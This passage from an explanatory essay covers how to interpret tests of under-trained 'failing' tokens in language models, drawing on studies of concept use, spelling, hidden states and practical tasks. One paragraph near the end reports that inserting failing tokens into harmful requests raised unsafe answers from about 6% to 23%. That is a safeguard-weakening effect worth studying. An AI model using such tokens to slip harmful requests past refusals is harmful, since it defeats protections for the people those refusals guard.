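In a further test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an example. Undoing the same doubling gives self-contradiction rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and about 1.5% for o3-mini. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore can't all come from a consistent but wrong idea of the concept.

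A critical reply on the LessWrong forum, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. It also points out that the study has no human baseline and says the doubling makes the results look worse. But the reply halves all three rates, which wrongly gives 20% for generating and editing.

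Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about memorised definitions. They simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. They give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they report no measured error rate for people, so the study doesn't establish that models fail in ways people never do. For the interpretation task, though, that comparison matters less than the finding that models often misused concepts they had just defined correctly. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be different now.

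*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly claims that models can explain a calculation procedure perfectly and still fail to carry it out. The closest evidence for Chinese phrases comes from Zhao and colleagues. The strongest model they tested couldn't always restore sound-alike phrases that it had defined correctly.

A tester can adapt the classification task to tokens. For 北京赛车, the model would read ten sentences and decide which ones use the phrase to refer to the lottery game. Unlike a request for an example sentence, this doesn't require the model to write the token.

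### Knowledge that the model can't reach through the token

A wrong explanation doesn't prove that the meaning is missing, because the model may be able to reach it another way. In the "fortawesome" example, splitting the token led the model to the right icon library. Tang and colleagues provide evidence of this on a larger scale.

Tang and colleagues took 2,000 random failing tokens from each of five models and, for each token, asked the model a question about an entity whose name contains it. The models gave relevant answers to 43.7% of the questions. The researchers then replaced the tokens with the splits that their search had found, keeping the text and the model's weights the same, and the figure rose to 69.3%. The search hadn't selected the splits for this task. For at least a quarter of the tokens, then, the model had relevant knowledge that it didn't retrieve from the single token.

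The scoring was lenient because GPT-5.6-Terra judged only whether each answer was "factually relevant to the named entity", so some vague or partly wrong answers may have counted. It agreed with a human on 94% of 50 answers. The rest of an entity's name could also give the tested model clues, but those clues were the same before and after the split.

If the tester can see the model's probabilities, there is another way to look for knowledge behind a wrong answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a base model that can't answer a psychological test in the required format but may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. For a token, the tester can compare a right and a wrong explanation, then repeat the comparison with a blank in place of the token:

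$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{token})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{token})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{blank})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{blank})}.$$

Suppose that after 北京赛车 the model gives "a lottery game" a probability of 0.02 and "a motor race" 0.01, while after the blank it gives them 0.01 and 0.04. Then $\Delta$ = ln 2 − ln 0.25 = 2.08. The positive value means the token made the right explanation more likely relative to the wrong one, even if the model would have written something else. One pair of explanations is weak evidence, so the tester should use several wordings of each.

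A value near zero, together with failures under several splits, would be fairly good evidence that the model doesn't know the phrase, though another prompt might still succeed.

### What a correct copy shows

The third premise is true if "recognised" means only that the model could tell the token apart from others. A correct copy requires at least that, unless the prompt gives the answer away. But a model can copy a phrase without knowing what it means, as GPT-4-turbo apparently did with some of the polluted phrases.

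Repeating a token correctly does not show that the model can spell it. Qwen3.8-27B repeated 231,436 tokens correctly but failed to spell 6,822 of them, or 2.9%.

CUTE separates spelling from meaning more directly. Edman and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024 a word and two candidates, and asked them to pick the candidate closer in meaning in one task and closer in spelling in another. Nearly all the models chose correctly on meaning 76% to 93% of the time. On spelling, all but Command-R+ and Llama 3 scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

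Yet the same models could spell words very well. They had trouble using what they could recite, much like the models that defined concepts and then misapplied them. Other CUTE tasks show the same gap. Command-R+ scored 72.8 points higher when inserting words into a sentence than when inserting letters into a word, so it must have understood the instruction. Edman and colleagues suspect that models spell well because their training data contains similar exercises.

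CUTE uses frequent words, so its results don't apply directly to rare tokens, but a tester can reuse its design. For 北京赛车, the two candidates could be 北京汽车 (the carmaker), which shares three of its four characters, and 彩票 ("lottery").

| What the model has learned | Closer in spelling | Closer in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither spelling nor meaning | guesses | guesses |
| Spelling and literal meaning | 北京汽车 | 北京汽车 |
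| Meaning in use, but not spelling | guesses | 彩票 |
| Spelling and meaning in use | 北京汽车 | 彩票 |

A guessing model has a one in four chance of producing the last row, so the test needs many tokens and should swap the order of the candidates. The test avoids two problems of the interpretation task, because the model doesn't have to write a free-text answer and nobody has to mark one. However, the candidates can give clues, as in any multiple-choice test.

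### Looking for the word inside the model

All these tests rely on what the model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine its *hidden states*, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used hidden states to test whether a model assembles a whole word after reading it in pieces. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures below are for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

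The first experiment tested whether the model represents real words differently from nonsense. The researchers took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple program then labelled each item as a word or nonsense, based on the four most similar hidden states among items with known labels. Its accuracy was up to 89% using the hidden state at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last, so the difference seems to depend on the model having read the complete word. A repetition task would not reveal this difference, because models can copy nonsense too.

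Next, they split words that normally are single tokens, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state $h_\ell$ at the last piece, after layer $\ell$, with the input embedding $e_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and picked the best match:

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \; e_v \cdot h_\ell.$$

Around layer 15, the best match was the original word more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original word was the best match in at least one layer. The model had put the word back together, which helps explain why splitting a failing token into smaller pieces so often works.

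The method is especially unreliable for failing tokens because it checks the hidden state against the token's own embedding. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4). A common word with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. An under-trained token with the embedding (0.03, 0.04) points in the same direction but scores only 0.25. It would rank below the common word even if the model had assembled the right phrase from the pieces.

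Kaplan and colleagues also used a method that doesn't need an embedding for the word. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and put a hidden state from an earlier run in place of X. With hidden states from the best layers, the model wrote out the original multi-token word 64% of the time. It succeeded with at least one layer for 77.4% of the words.

They suggest that the model may have no entry for the remaining words in its "inner lexicon", but it may have stored some of them in a form that this prompt can't retrieve. On the other hand, the 77.4% figure is somewhat high because the test gave each word a chance at every layer.

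The prompt is a repetition task with a hidden state in place of a token. A success shows that the vector identifies the word, but not that the model knows what the word means. To test whether the model knows the meaning, a tester could put the same vector in place of X in a question such as "What does X mean?" and mark the answer like any other explanation.

The most informative test of a failing token would be to give the model the same text both as the whole token and split into smaller pieces. If the model explains the phrase from the hidden state of the last piece but not from that of the whole token, it has the knowledge but can't retrieve it from the token. Kaplan and colleagues also added their assembled vectors to a model's vocabulary as new entries, without changing its existing weights, and the model predicted text at least as well as before. A phrase can therefore work as a single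 token if its vector is good, which is further reason to think poor embeddings cause many token failures.

Finding information in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it. Interfering with the mechanism gives stronger evidence, as when Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads. Even that shows only how a model handles words, and whether this counts as understanding depends on what the term means. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from inside models make it hard to maintain that they merely imitate language, but only when combined with a theory of understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* describes understanding something as having a mental model of it that supports prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would happen if things were different, which takes much more than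 recovering a word's identity from a vector.

### Whether a failed test predicts trouble in use

Many testers care less about understanding than about whether a token will cause errors in practice. Tang and colleagues tested the 2,000 failing tokens from each of the five models on two practical tasks as well as the entity questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers with the original tokens and with the replacement splits.

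| Task | What the model had to do | Original tokens | Replacement splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity question | answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Sentence copying | repeat a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| Code completion | finish a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6 | 68.3 |

With the original tokens, 70.7% of the sampled tokens failed at least one task. The figure ranged from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. (In one passage, Tang and colleagues call 70.7% the share of inputs that failed. It is a share of tokens. The share of failed inputs was 54.8%.)

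The same tokens tended to fail multiple tasks. If failures on the three tasks were independent, about $1 - 0.437 \times 0.395 \times 0.526$, or 91%, of the tokens would have failed at least one. Only 70.7% did, so those tokens must have failed an average of 2.3 tasks each. This is what one would expect if some tokens cause problems in almost any task and others cause few.

The other 29.3% of the failing tokens passed all three practical tasks. Some of them may have failed only the counting test, as did an average of 21.6% of the failing tokens in these five models. Tang and colleagues don't report practical results separately for tokens that failed only that test. The differences between models don't support this explanation, since Gemma 4 E4B has far more counting-only failures than Llama 3.1 70B and still did worse on the practical tasks. But Gemma is also a much smaller model, which could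 hide the effect.

Passing the repetition task doesn't guarantee that the model will copy the token correctly in a sentence either. Of Gemma 4 E4B's failing tokens, 48.6% failed repetition, but 66.7% of a sample of these tokens failed sentence copying. Allowing for sampling error, at least 18% of the failing tokens must therefore have passed repetition but failed sentence copying. In some of these cases, the model may have miscopied a different word.

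#### The missing comparison with ordinary tokens

Tang and colleagues didn't run the three tasks on ordinary tokens, so it isn't clear how much a failed test raises the risk. Failing tokens would be 2.4 times as likely to cause trouble if 30% of ordinary tokens also failed at least one task, but only 1.2 times as likely if 60% did. Copying a whole sentence exactly and answering questions about obscure entities could be hard with any token.

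The replacement splits partly address this problem because they change the token but not the task. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the original tokens caused at least 22.6 of the 54.8 percentage points of error. The remaining 32.2 points could come from tokens without a good split or from the difficulty of the tasks.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are more reassuring. Tang and colleagues also ran ten models on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Only 1.9% of the items contained a failing token. They had replacement splits for the tokens in 489 of these items, counting an item once for each model. With the original tokens, the models answered 66.1% of the 489 correctly, compared with about 66.4% expected from each benchmark's overall accuracy for the same mix of items. The failing tokens made no visible difference, but the margin of error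 is about four points, so a small effect is still possible. Using the replacement splits improved five of the 489 results and worsened two.

The damage also doesn't seem to spread to the words around the token. In another test, three models read sentences containing a failing token and answered questions about the other words. They got 89.4% right with the original tokens and 89.3% with the splits.

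Failing tokens may matter more for safety. When Tang and colleagues put them into harmful requests, three models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, compared with 6.1% when the tokens were replaced without changing the text. The difference must have come from how the models received the text. There is no figure for the same requests without the tokens.

A failed token test is therefore a useful warning of errors when the answer depends on that exact string, such as a product name, database field or code identifier. It is a poor predictor of errors in other text that contains the token.

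### Which inferences the results allow

The extra tests in the last column won't always give a clear answer, but each addresses the main alternative explanation.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show | Extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation of a transparent phrase | the model got the characters or the meaning from the token | that it had stored the meaning | explain made-up phrases of the same kind |
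| Correct explanation of a phrase with a misleading literal meaning | the model has learned how people use the phrase | that it can apply this knowledge | sort sentences into correct and incorrect uses |
| Wrong explanation | the model didn't retrieve the meaning from this token with this prompt | that it doesn't know the phrase | give it the same text in smaller tokens |
| Correct copy | the model identified the token and could write its text | that it knows the spelling or meaning | compare candidates by spelling and by meaning |
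| Wrong copy | something went wrong between reading and writing | which of the two failed, or that the meaning is missing | pick the token from a list that matches a description |
| Word recovered from a hidden state | the model assembled the word's identity | that it knows the meaning or uses the information | put the hidden state into a question about meaning, then disable the mechanism |
| Word not recovered from a hidden state | this method found no usable trace of it | that the model has no entry for the word | try another method and check it on words the model explains well |
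| Token fails repetition, spelling or counting | a risk of errors in tasks that depend on the exact string | a risk in ordinary text, or how far the risk exceeds that of other tokens | run the practical tasks on matched ordinary tokens |
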